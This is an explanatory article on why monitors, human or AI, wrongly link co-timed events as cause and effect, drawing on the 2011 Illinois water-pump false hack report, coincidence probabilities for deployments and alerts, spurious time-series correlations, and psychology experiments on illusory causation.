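# False Causal Links Between Co-Timed Events in AI Oversight and Monitoring

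## What is a false causal link between co-timed events?

A false causal link is a claim that one event caused another when it did not. Such claims are easy to make when the events are co-timed, meaning that they happen within the same short stretch of time. The first event sometimes does cause the second, but the two may also be unrelated, or a third event may have caused both. Logicians use the term post hoc inference for concluding that X caused Y only because X came before Y. People who look after computer networks, power grids or water plants face this problem when several things go wrong in one afternoon. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own, face it when they read a system's records to investigate its failures.

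### The Springfield water pump

In early November 2011, a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district, a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. The district had other pumps, and according to the Daily Herald's *Feds say Illinois water system wasn't really hacked*, its 2,200 rural customers never lost service. On 8 November the district called in a computer repairman, who went through the control system's time-stamped logs. He found a connection in June from an internet address in Russia, listed with the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor whose company had helped set up the system.

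According to Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, the district then passed the information to the Environmental Protection Agency. One of the district's trustees said it did so out of caution. The news then reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a "fusion center" where state police work with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). On 10 November the center sent out a notice titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion".

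The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2011) published passages from the notice. They tell a complete story in which hackers stole passwords from the company that made the control software, logged in from Russia, and made the system switch on and off until the pump burned out. The notice also tied two other observations to the attack. Operators had noticed minor glitches in remote access over the previous two or three months, which now looked like traces of the intruder. The logs also mentioned phpMyAdmin, a common database management tool, as did the logs from a recent attack on a server at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the notice concluded that the method of attack was the same.

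Five days later, DHS's intelligence office repeated the claims as fact, and they went into a daily briefing for Congress and the intelligence agencies (Zetter, 2012, *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*). The public learned of the claims from Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant who had obtained the notice and blogged about it. Time's *Hackers Blow Up Illinois Water Utility…or Not* dates the start of the media frenzy to 18 November.

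ICS-CERT, the DHS team that handles emergencies in industrial control systems, learned of the notice on 16 November and found nothing in the log file to support it. The team then travelled to Springfield, interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected more records. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, states that the team and the FBI found no sign of an intrusion or stolen passwords, and no malicious traffic from Russia or any other foreign country.

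Mimlitz made the June login himself while on a family holiday in Russia, after the district rang his mobile phone and asked him to look at some data charts. He changed nothing. He told Zetter that the glitches had a separate explanation, which was that the remote-access computer was old and another contractor had altered the network badly about a year before. Mimlitz also said the logs indicated an electrical or mechanical failure in the pump. Weinstein's *Panic over "cyberattack" on water plant caused by already failing pump* quotes a Washington Post story that said the same pump had malfunctioned several times in recent years. ICS-CERT was still analysing the pump when it published its bulletin, so the evidence against hacking is much stronger than the evidence for any particular cause of the pump's failure.

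Nobody has established who first linked the login to the pump. According to the notice, the repair company discovered the hack, but Zetter could not determine whether the repairman or the fusion center made the link, and the state police and DHS each blamed the other.

The login and the pump failure were five months apart, so they were not co-timed. Only the glitches happened close to the breakdown. The login became linked to the pump through the repairman's search. He opened the logs because the pump had failed, and with that failure in mind, anything strange in months of entries could look like a lead.

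A monitor is a person, program or AI agent that watches a system's records and reports what looks wrong. In the Springfield case, the repairman acted as a monitor, and the fusion center did too, from a distance. An anomaly is a reading or event that departs from what is normal for the system, such as the dead pump, the Russian address or the glitches. An alert is a message that software sends automatically when it detects an anomaly. An employee noticed the trouble in Springfield, but large web services depend on alerts.

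A deployment is a change to a system's running software or its settings, such as the contractor's change to the network. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large services running, calls it a "push". Root cause analysis means tracing a failure back from its symptoms to the fault that started it. The handbook defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the same event will not happen again in the same way. The Russian login does not meet that definition, because the pump would still have burned out in November if the district had changed every password and blocked every foreign address in June.

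### Four explanations for two anomalies

When two anomalies appear together, the first may have caused the second, the second may have caused the first, something else may have caused both, or they may have coincided by chance. Suppose that within one minute, an online shop's database starts responding slowly (X) and requests to the site jump (Y). Any of the four explanations could account for these readings.

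| Explanation | What happened | What further checks would show |
|---|---|---|
| X caused Y | The slow database made pages hang, and impatient visitors kept pressing "reload" | The extra requests are repeats from people already on the site |
| Y caused X | A newsletter brought in a crowd, whose requests overloaded the database | The visitors are new, and the database recovers as they leave |
| Common cause | A deployment removed an index that speeds up database searches, and also made each page send its requests twice | Both anomalies start with the deployment and stop when engineers undo it |
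| Coincidence | A scheduled backup slowed the database just as a newsletter brought in visitors, too few to strain it | The database slows during every backup, visitors or no visitors |

The four cases look alike on a chart. If the monitoring software takes one reading a minute, the chart doesn't even show which of the two anomalies came first.

The first three explanations go back to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) calls two events A and B correlated if they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, or p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). Reichenbach argued that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or both have a common cause. For example, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and the storm that follows, but the falling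 reading doesn't cause the storm. Once the pressure is known, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. An investigator can therefore check for a common cause by holding the suspected third factor fixed and seeing whether the correlation disappears.

The principle concerns events that recur, however, and an incident may happen only once. Reichenbach's own example is a theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat together. Suppose they get tainted food on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on such a night and 0.1 on any other. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, against 2.9% if their illnesses were independent, and over a long tour that gap reveals the common cause. But on a single night when both are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%. In the other 12% of cases, they fell ill separately.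 A monitor looking at one incident faces the same uncertainty, usually without knowing any of the probabilities.

Timing can still be a useful clue. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, from the same handbook, recommends recent changes as a good place to start, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. The chapter also describes an investigation in which timing gave both a good clue and a misleading one. A customer's application had become almost ten times slower. A developer noticed that one type of database call had increased along with the delays, which suggested a missing index. The engineers dropped this theory when they saw that images, which never came from that database, were also loading slowly. They had also noticed a small, brief rise in writes to the database just before the slowdown, but had dismissed it as a coincidence.

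The real cause was a security scanner. Because of an old bug, its scan had stored thousands of needless access records in half an hour, and the application then checked all of them on every request. Storing those records would account for the writes. The engineers had pursued a meaningless correlation and set aside the writes, which were probably related to the problem.

It can be reasonable to suspect hackers when a water pump stops. In late July 2026 an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found the treatment plant's pump dead, and this time there was an attack. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reported that the attackers had hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and that the FBI had confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. Officials suspected Iran but had not formally named a culprit. On its own, the Braham failure proved no more than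 the one in Springfield had. A cluster of similar failures within a few days, among utilities that rely on the same kind of internet-connected equipment, supported a common cause.

### Three errors that look alike

A monitor can get causes wrong in at least three ways. It can link events that have no causal connection, as the fusion center did. It can reverse cause and effect, for instance by blaming a rush of visitors for a slow database when the slow database made visitors reload the page. Or it can mistake a symptom for the root cause, for instance by correctly tracing a slow website to a slow database but missing the failing disk that slowed the database. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* notes that one person's symptom is another person's cause. For example, slow database reads are a symptom to the database team and a cause to the website team.

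Of these errors, only the first, the false link, invents a connection. A monitor that reverses cause and effect, or stops at a symptom, has still found events that belong together, so anyone who follows up on its report will look in roughly the right part of the system. A false link can send them to an unrelated part. Events with a common cause are an intermediate case. In the deployment example, saying that the slow database caused the extra requests is claiming a false link, but the two anomalies do belong to one incident. To avoid mixing such pairs with pure coincidences, the usual measure, the false-link rate, is the share of *unrelated* co-timed pairs that a monitor reports as causally linked.

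Published error counts seldom separate these three errors. Many studies of diagnosis score only whether the monitor named the right root cause, so all three count as the same miss. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how language models reason about failures in cloud systems, uses finer categories, but they do not match the three errors either. Its "temporal misordering" category covers both reversals and false links. In the example given, memory and disk anomalies begin at 12:15, a background save begins at 12:20, and the model names the save as the cause. The save cannot have caused anomalies that began before it, but the anomalies may have triggered the save (a reversal) or been unrelated to it (a false link).

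Another category, "spurious causal attribution", is closer to a false causal link. It applies when a model claims that X caused Y without adequate support, such as blaming one machine's disk activity for delays in a shipping service that does not run on that machine. The category can still include true claims, because an unsupported guess can turn out to be correct.

A false causal link is also different from a false alarm. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates anomaly detection, which decides whether anything abnormal is present, from failure diagnosis, which locates or explains a failure. In Springfield, the detection was correct. The pump had burned out, the remote access was unreliable, and somebody had logged in from Russia. The analysts went wrong in the diagnosis, when they inferred causal links between these facts. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) makes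 a similar distinction in a tool for examining the records of AI agents. The tool sorts its findings into anomalies, errors and failures, and maps how they are related, so an odd reading does not automatically count as an error.

### Why the error matters in oversight

The most obvious harm from a false causal link is that people fix the wrong thing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that change as they operate, gives the example of operators who retrain a model when they should have quarantined its stored memory. Retraining takes effort and may look like a fix, but it leaves the bad memory in place. The survey attributes such mistakes to incident records that show only the agent's final answer or action, not what shaped it. With so little recorded, people can easily blame whatever else happened at the time.

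Automation can make a false causal link harder to undo. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that improves customer-service agents by training them on their own failures, and it requires evidence about the cause before any training. If an agent fails just after someone has changed its written instructions, the timing alone does not show that the instructions caused the failure. A model trained to correct a failure that was actually caused by one of its tools may learn to work around the tool, which then stays broken and becomes harder to notice.

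Innocent people and systems can also be blamed. An AI agent that did something unusual a few minutes before an outage is as easy to suspect as a contractor with a Russian address beside his name. Mimlitz was lucky that the logs were thorough and that investigators came to talk to him. The Associated Press (2011) reported that he spent nearly four hours with them and said a single phone call at the start would have cleared up the matter. According to the Senate inquiry that Zetter described, DHS's intelligence office never told Congress or the intelligence agencies that its report was wrong, and officials there defended the report as a success because it had generated interest.

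## How often do unrelated events coincide by chance?

When a system changes often, almost every failure comes shortly after some change, whether or not the two are related. The more frequent the changes, the less this timing should count as evidence that a change caused the failure.

### A change shortly before a failure

Suppose that engineers make changes at random moments, at an average rate of r per hour, and that something then fails for an unrelated reason. An investigator looks back over a window of W hours before the failure. To find the chance that this window contains at least one change, divide it into n equal slices, each too short to hold more than one. Each slice contains a change with probability rW/n, so all of them are empty with probability (1 − rW/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rW), where e is about 2.718. The chance of finding at least one change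 is therefore:

1 − e^(−rW)

The product rW is the average number of changes per window. With two changes an hour and a 30-minute window, rW is 1 and the chance of at least one change in the window is 63%. With 20 changes an hour and the same window, rW is 10 and the chance is over 99.9%.

| Rate of changes | 5-minute window | 30-minute window | 24-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.3% | 2% | 63% |
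| Two an hour | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Twenty an hour | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Engineers at ING, a large bank, made about 175,000 changes to its live systems in a year, an average of 20 an hour (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, *Learning from Change*, 2026). AI is likely to push such rates up. In *AI in SRE*, a paper on how Google uses AI to keep its services running, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that organisations hope to quadruple the number of code changes they produce. If a team went from two changes an hour to eight, the chance of at least one change falling in a given 30-minute window would rise from 63% to 98%.

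Many of a bank's changes could not have affected a given failure, so the relevant rate counts only those that could have. If the failed service and the parts it relies on change only once a day, there is a 2% chance that a change falls in the half-hour before the failure by coincidence, so a change in that window deserves attention. But it can be hard to know which changes to leave out. Kapel and colleagues point out that in large systems nobody has a complete view of how the components depend on each other, so an investigator who narrows the search too far may exclude the real cause.

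The same formula applies to log entries that occur at random. In Springfield, the suspicious login came five months before the pump failed. If odd-looking entries appeared in those logs once a month on average, the chance of finding at least one in the five months before the failure was over 99%.

### Many alerts in one day

Coincidences between alerts are even more common, because any alert can coincide with any other. Suppose a company has 100 alert rules, such as one that fires when a disk is nearly full, and each fires independently once a day at a random time. Any two rules have about a 0.7% chance of firing within five minutes of each other, because the window from five minutes before one alert to five minutes after it covers ten of the day's 1,440 minutes. But 100 rules form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so about 34 pairs will fire within five minutes of each other on an average day.

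Any single alert has about a 50% chance of having at least one unrelated alert within five minutes of it. On an average day, about six of the 161,700 possible groups of three alerts will fall entirely within a five-minute span, and each of these groups can easily look like a single incident.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of streams, so 200 streams would produce about 138 coincidences a day. Even a monitor that mistook only 10% of coincidences for causal links would report three or four false links a day from the original 100 streams, and about 14 from 200.

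### What the timing does establish

Engineers have good reason to suspect changes when a system fails. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's handbook, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives a similar figure, based on thousands of postmortems (reviews that engineers write after an incident) from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and new settings triggered 31%, while hardware triggered 2%.

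These figures are old, but Kapel and colleagues still relied on the 70% figure in 2026, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues offer no newer one. The figures also depend on what engineers concluded after each incident. If a postmortem blamed a deployment only because of its timing, the statistic includes that false link.

Even if most outages come from changes, very few changes lead to outages. These two proportions are easy to confuse. At ING, engineers blamed about 2.4% of changes for a serious incident.

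Bayes' rule shows how much the timing adds to the 70%. It multiplies the starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Here, the starting odds that a change is to blame are 70 to 30, and the evidence is that the last half-hour contains at least one change. Suppose for simplicity that harmful changes always do their damage within half an hour. The window is then certain to contain a change if one is to blame, and contains one with probability 1 − e^(−rW) if not. The timing therefore multiplies the odds by 1 / (1 − e^(−rW)).

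With one change a day, this factor is about 49, and the probability that a change is to blame rises from 70% to 99%. With two changes an hour, the factor is 1.6 and the probability rises to 79%. With 20 an hour, the factor is almost exactly 1 and the probability stays at 70%, because the investigator would almost certainly have found a change in the window anyway.

On the busiest system, the investigator also has to decide which change to blame. If the window contains ten changes and nothing distinguishes them, each has a 7% chance of being the cause, and there is a 30% chance that none of them is. Software that automatically flags the latest deployment as the cause would be wrong 93% of the time in this situation.

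The 70% is probably also too high for a half-hour window. Google does not report how soon after a change its outages began, and some changes introduce a fault that does no damage for days.

Engineers could undo all ten changes instead of choosing one, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that this can also remove critical bug fixes and security patches. It is usually better to look at what each change did. Suppose one of the ten altered the component that failed, and such a change is 20 times as likely as any of the others to cause this kind of failure. Its chance of being the cause is then 20/29 of the 70%, or 48%, and the chance for each of the others drops to about 2%.

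### Why random events look clustered

Random events also come in bursts, and people have long mistaken these for a pattern. Several alerts in a burst likewise look more suspicious than the same number spread over a day. During the German flying-bomb attacks on London in the Second World War, people often claimed that the bombs fell in clusters. Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, tested this claim by dividing 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counting how many of the 537 bombs had hit each one.

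The average was m = 537/576, or about 0.93 bombs per square. If every bomb was equally likely to hit any square, the Poisson distribution gives the expected number of squares with exactly k hits as 576 × e^(−m) × m^k / k!. When k is 0, this becomes 576 × e^(−m), with the same e^(−m) as in the chance of an empty window above.

| Bombs in the square | Actual squares | Squares expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
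| None | 229 | 226.7 |
| One | 211 | 211.4 |
| Two | 93 | 98.5 |
| Three | 35 | 30.6 |
| Four | 7 | 7.1 |
| Five or more | 1 | 1.6 |

The two columns nearly match, and Clarke calculated that random bombing would produce a worse match 88% of the time. If the bombs had clustered, more squares than expected would have had no hits or many hits, and fewer would have had a number in between. Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated the test using digitised wartime damage maps. They did not know exactly which area Clarke had used, but the hits in a similar area, with 532 bombs, also fitted the Poisson distribution well.

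The mathematician William Feller used Clarke's bomb counts in *Observations Fitting the Poisson Distribution* to illustrate that randomness looks like clustering to the untrained eye. Nothing steered later bombs away from where earlier ones had landed, so the hits were less evenly spread than people tend to expect of random events.

The same arithmetic applies to time. If a monitor receives 537 unrelated alerts at random times over 576 hours (24 days), about 227 of those hours should have no alerts and about 39 should have three or more.

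Searching many time periods for clusters turns up more extreme ones than checking a single period chosen in advance. Suppose unrelated alerts arrive at an average of one an hour. The chance of six or more in any particular hour is about 1 in 1,700, so an analyst who had picked that hour in advance would be right to be surprised. But a year has 8,760 hours, and on average about five of them will contain six or more alerts. An analyst who searches the year's records for the busiest hour is over 99% likely to find a cluster at least this large. To keep the chance of a false alarm to about 1% a year, the analyst would have to ignore any hour with fewer than nine alerts.

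Even that threshold is too low if the analyst also tries ten-minute and one-day windows, or looks separately at each type of alert, because each extra search is another opportunity for a striking coincidence. In 1989, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller used the name "law of truly large numbers" for the principle that, with enough opportunities, even very unlikely coincidences become likely.

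### Measurements that drift together

Monitors also compare measurements that drift gradually, such as memory use and the number of visitors to a site. Two such measurements can rise together even when neither affects the other. People usually check for a relationship by calculating the correlation, but this is badly misleading for measurements that drift. Correlation runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1 (they move in perfect step).

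*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, both of which fell between 1866 and 1911. According to the standard test, the odds against getting such a figure by chance were many millions to one.

Yule called the correlation a fluke. He thought it absurd to suppose that the two declines were causally related, even indirectly through a common cause such as the progress of science, which he imagined an enthusiast proposing. The standard test had failed because it assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Each year's figures were close to the previous year's, so the 46 years of data contained far less information than 46 independent observations would have.

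To show how this happens, Yule used two identical waves, one running a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero, but a short stretch of each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation over that stretch is usually close to +1 or −1. When a monitor compares slowly changing measurements over an hour, that hour may be just such a short stretch.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the standard test finds a relationship between unrelated series. They simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The test should have wrongly found a relationship in about 5% of the pairs, but it did so in about three-quarters of them. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the error rate was 96%.

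Comparing the steps from one value to the next, instead of the values themselves, mostly solved the problem. The error rate fell to 8% with one explanatory series and 6% with five. A monitor using this method would check whether memory use jumps in the same minutes as the number of visitors, not whether both have risen since the morning. Granger and Newbold recommended this approach but warned that it does not always work. For a second type of drifting series, the test still gave false results about twice as often as it should have.

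Tracking two unrelated random walks for longer does not tend to bring their correlation closer to zero. *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) shows mathematically that the correlation between long, independent random walks averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 0.49, so values of 0.5 or −0.5 are ordinary.

More sophisticated statistics have the same weakness. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, examined distance correlation, a measure designed to detect any kind of relationship, including curved ones. It runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks towards 0 as data accumulate if the measurements are unrelated and don't drift. In their simulations of unrelated random walks, it averaged about 0.5 with both 50 and 5,000 observations.

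A common safeguard is to shuffle one series many times and see how often the shuffled versions match the other series as well as the original does. Zhu and Xie proved that for long random walks this test almost always finds a relationship that does not exist. Shuffling removes the drift, so the shuffled versions rarely match as well as the original. Their result covers only complete shuffling, and methods that preserve the order within stretches of the data may do better.

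### When events are not independent

The formulas for changes and alerts assume that events arrive independently and at a constant rate. Clarke chose an area where the density of bombs was nearly constant, but Shaw and Shaw found fewer hits in north London, so constant density is doubtful for the city as a whole. Feller noted that telephone calls don't fit the Poisson distribution when they depend on each other, as when several households share a line. Changes and alerts also come in bunches, which can make coincidences more or less common than the formulas predict.

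Schedules can cause unrelated events to cluster. ING's engineers, for example, deploy each change within an agreed time window. Suppose that a team makes 48 changes a day, all during the same four hours. A failure at a random time of day then has only an 18% chance of following a change within half an hour, compared with 63% if the changes were made at random times throughout the day. But if the failure comes towards the end of those four hours, the chance is over 99%. Shared working hours can also cause alerts to cluster. If the 100 alert streams fire only during the same eight hours of the day, the number of pairs within five minutes of each other rises from 34 to about 103, although no alert has caused another.

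Shared components can have a much stronger effect. One failing disk may set off alerts in every service that stores data on it, and a monitor that dismissed those alerts as coincidence would miss a real incident.

Failures also lead to changes, because engineers try to fix what broke. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined the software of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, which has more than 2,800 code repositories. Five of them received 75% of the changes that followed incidents, while the five with the most other changes received only 22% of those changes. If engineers make several attempts to repair an unstable service, its next failure will probably come soon after one of them, even if the original fault caused it.

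An investigator can allow for much of this bunching by using the system's own history instead of a formula. If a failure happened on a Tuesday afternoon, the investigator can compare it with other Tuesday afternoons when nothing failed. If 90% of the half-hours on those afternoons contained a change, finding one in the half-hour before the failure is very weak evidence that the change caused it. If only 2% did, the change is worth investigating.

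## How readily do people infer a cause from timing?

People rely heavily on timing when they judge causes, sometimes even when better evidence points to a different answer. Psychologists measure this with simple tasks in which they control what causes what, so they know when a participant has claimed a false link.

### Short and long delays

In a 1989 experiment, Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson asked people to judge whether pressing a button made a triangle light up on a screen. The button worked, but sometimes only after a delay. Greville and Buehner (2012) report in *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* that participants could not tell a button that took four seconds or more to work from one that did nothing. Bechlivanidis (2015), in *The Arrow of Time Through the Causal Lens*, puts the limit at about two seconds. Both figures fit the pattern Greville and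 Buehner describe, in which ratings drop sharply as soon as there is any delay and then level off.

Greville and Buehner's version of the task helps explain the difficulty. Their 91 students could press a button as often as they liked for two minutes at a time. Each press had a 50% or 75% chance of lighting the triangle, either at once or after two or five seconds. The triangle also lit by itself at a random moment in every ten-second period. With a five-second delay, one of these unprompted flashes often came between a press and its real effect, and the two kinds looked the same.

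In *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*, Buehner and May tested the idea that when a press causes a flash after a delay, people mistakenly count the press as having done nothing, and then count the flash as having happened by itself.

The length of a delay seems to matter less than what else happens during it. *Causal induction in time* (Gong, 2023) describes an experiment by Lagnado and Speekenbrink in which participants watched seismic waves and earthquakes and judged which kind of wave caused the earthquakes. Doubling the delay made no difference when the experimenters also doubled the time that participants spent watching. The judgements depended more on how likely other waves were to occur between the cause and the earthquake. This is sensible, because anything that happens during the delay is another possible cause. Half an hour leaves room for about ten other changes on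 a system with 20 changes an hour, but usually for none on a system with one change a day.

Knowing how something works also weakens the preference for short delays. In a series of studies between 2002 and 2004, Buehner and May found that people accept a long delay if they believe the mechanism needs time. Gong describes a later experiment by Buehner and McGregor in which a ball rolled through a device and switched on a light. Participants who knew that the ball needed time to reach the switch attributed the light to the ball more strongly when it came on after a few seconds than when it came on instantly. An engineer who knows that a faulty setting takes six hours to fill a disk can search for the cause further back than the last ten minutes.

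People can use delays to tell a chain of causes from a common cause. In another experiment that Gong describes, participants repeatedly saw A happen, then B, then C. If the gap between B and C was always about the same, they tended to conclude that A caused B and B caused C. If the gap between A and C was steady and the gap between B and C varied, they tended to conclude that A caused both B and C. This ability depends on seeing the sequence many times, which an investigator of a single incident cannot do.

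Beliefs about causes can also distort the perception of time. Two events seem closer together when people think that one caused the other. Bechlivanidis found that people who strongly believe that one event caused another may see the supposed cause happen first even when it happened second. A witness's timeline of an incident may therefore reflect the witness's theory of what caused it, so investigators should take times from the logs where they can.

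### Following the order of appearance

The laboratory task closest to reading logs comes from Lagnado and Sloman's *Time as a guide to cause* (2006). Participants imagined a virus spreading between four computers. They watched clips showing the order in which the virus appeared on the machines, then judged which computers were connected. As Bechlivanidis explains, participants were told that a computer always caught the virus from a connected computer. They were also told that the time between infection and the virus appearing could vary, so the order in which the virus appeared could differ from the order in which it spread.

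The sensible strategy was to ignore the order and look at which machines caught the virus in the same clips. Suppose the virus spreads from computer A to B and from B to C, and each connection passes it on 80% of the time. In 100 outbreaks that start at A, the virus will reach all three computers about 64 times, stop at B about 16 times and never leave A about 20 times. Suppose also that C always shows the virus before B does.

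The order of appearance then wrongly suggests that the virus went from A to C and from C to B. The infection records correctly indicate that C catches it from B. C never had the virus without B, but B had it 16 times without C, so B cannot be catching it from C.

Most of Lagnado and Sloman's participants chose connections that matched the order of appearance, even though they had been warned about the delays. Gong later built a statistical model that works out connections from the timing of individual events. Its answers had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' answers across three of the study's conditions. According to *The order of things* (2014), people also follow the order of events when it contradicts the results of interventions, in which somebody deliberately changes one thing to see what happens.

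The participants may have relied on the order of events partly because comparing dozens of infection records was so hard that order seemed like the only usable clue. Bechlivanidis describes experiments by White in which people did very badly at a similar task without any information about timing. They had to work out which of five species in a nature reserve ate which, using only the changes in the species' numbers.

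Alerts can mislead in the same way as the virus, because their timestamps show when software detected a symptom. If one rule checks a database every minute and another checks a queue of unsent messages every ten minutes, the queue can fail first but its alert can arrive second. Unlike the participants, an engineer can usually check the queue's own records to find out when it stopped.

### When there is no connection to find

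The computers in Lagnado and Sloman's study were connected, and participants only had to work out how. In a null-contingency experiment, the outcome is equally likely with and without the supposed cause, so the correct answer is that there is no connection. A typical participant sees the records of 40 to 50 invented patients, some of whom took a drug and some of whom recovered, then rates how well the drug works.

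The same set-up can describe an online service. Suppose a monitor records, for each of 16 half-hour periods, whether there was a change to the system and whether there was an alert.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 9 | 3 |
| No change | 3 | 1 |

Researchers measure the contingency as the probability of the outcome with the cause minus its probability without the cause. Here, alerts appeared in 9 of the 12 periods with a change and in 3 of the 4 periods without one. Both proportions are 75%, so the contingency is zero, and these records give no reason to think that changes cause alerts. But a monitor who looks only at the top left cell will see nine periods with both a change and an alert.

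Now suppose changes and alerts each occur in only 25% of the periods. The contingency is still zero, but a change and an alert coincide in one period out of 16. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review 20 years of such experiments and report that people see a stronger connection when the outcome is frequent. People also see a stronger connection when the supposed cause is frequent, especially if the outcome is frequent too.

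Busy systems meet both conditions. With two changes an hour at random times, 63% of half-hour periods contain a change. With 100 alert rules that each fire once a day, about 88% contain an alert. If the two are unrelated, about 55% of half-hour periods will contain both, almost the same proportion as in the table.

Frequent changes also make the comparison harder, because the monitor needs some periods without a change. With 20 changes an hour, only about one half-hour in 22,000 passes without a change, so the monitor would wait 15 months on average for one. An investigator on such a system has to compare narrower categories, such as periods with and without a change to one component.

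Real records do not come divided into periods either, and the choice of periods affects the answer. Gong divides an example timeline, with three occurrences of a possible cause and five of an effect, into periods in three different ways. The effect accompanied the cause three times out of three in one version, twice in another, and never in the third. An investigator who chooses the window length after looking at the incident can easily choose one that makes the suspected cause seem to have produced it.

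### How large is the illusion?

Many of these studies ask people to rate a cause from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective). The correct answer is 0, so any mistake or hesitation raises the average. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, tested how much this matters. They showed 119 people a machine that sometimes lit up and sometimes gave a fictional Mr X an electric shock. The light and the shocks were unrelated, and the numbers were in the same proportions as in the table above.

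One group rated the light on the usual scale and averaged 57. The other group used a scale from −100 (the light definitely prevents shocks) to +100 (it definitely causes them) and averaged 39. The usual scale therefore exaggerates the illusion, but the lower figure is still well above zero. The experiment also shows that the illusion extends beyond outcomes people want, such as recovering from an illness, to outcomes they don't want. This matters for monitoring, where the outcomes are mostly failures.

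The participants also underestimated how often the shocks came when the light was off. The true rate was 75% whether the light was on or off, but they estimated 72% with it on and 45% with it off, perhaps because they had seen only eight examples with it off. Poor estimates cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment, where the light and the shocks each appeared half the time, the participants learned both rates accurately and still rated the light as a cause.

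A separate objection is that people may recognise a coincidence reasonably well and still lean towards reporting a connection. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024) separated the two using signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they require before choosing an answer. In their experiment, 371 students clicked on a circle and then gained points, lost points or saw no change. The students had to say whether the click had caused the result, which it had in half of the trials.

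The students were right about 80% of the time after practice. Their mistakes were more often false claims that they had caused the result, especially when they had gained points. The 80% figure may be too optimistic for incident work, because the students were judging their own actions and learned after every trial whether they had been right, while a monitor usually judges events caused by others and may never learn the right answer.

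A monitor that is right 80% of the time can still report many false links. Suppose it recognises 90% of real connections and correctly dismisses 70% of coincidences. If half of the pairs it examines are really connected, as in the experiment, its accuracy will be 80%. But if only two pairs in 100 are connected, it will report about 29 false links and about two real ones. The bias matters much more in the second case because nearly all the pairs are coincidences.

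### Explaining the set-up and looking at more cases

Some researchers have questioned whether participants in the drug experiments are making a mistake. The instructions rarely explain why some patients took the drug and others did not. Lovibond and colleagues pointed out that a participant could reasonably imagine that the two groups differed in some other way. If only the sickest patients took the drug, for example, an equal recovery rate would suggest that it worked.

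Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated*, tested this explanation with 260 people. Half learned that a coin toss had decided who took the drug, and they saw the coin land before each patient. Both groups saw 18 of 24 treated patients and 18 of 24 untreated patients recover. People who knew about the coin gave an average rating of 54.5, and those who did not gave an average of 52.5. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with an explanation of why random assignment matters and excluded anyone who failed a test on it.

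These ratings are probably too high because the scale was one-sided, but this does not affect the comparison between the groups. Most participants (88%) said that the untreated patients had recovered naturally. For the treated patients, only 24% credited natural recovery alone, while 58% credited both natural recovery and the drug. An investigator who accepts that a service often fails by itself can make the same mistake by still blaming the latest deployment for part of the latest failure.

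People may also form false beliefs because they stop collecting information too early. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021), in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, let participants decide how many patient records to read, from 9 to 90, before rating a useless drug. In a separate task afterwards, participants drew coloured beads from a box until they felt ready to say whether it held mostly red or mostly blue ones. Those who decided after only a few beads tended to believe more strongly in the drug.

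The researchers had expected hasty people to be misled because they read too few records, but their results did not support this. Something else may make the same people both quick to decide and quick to see causes. It is therefore uncertain whether making a hasty investigator read more records would prevent false links.

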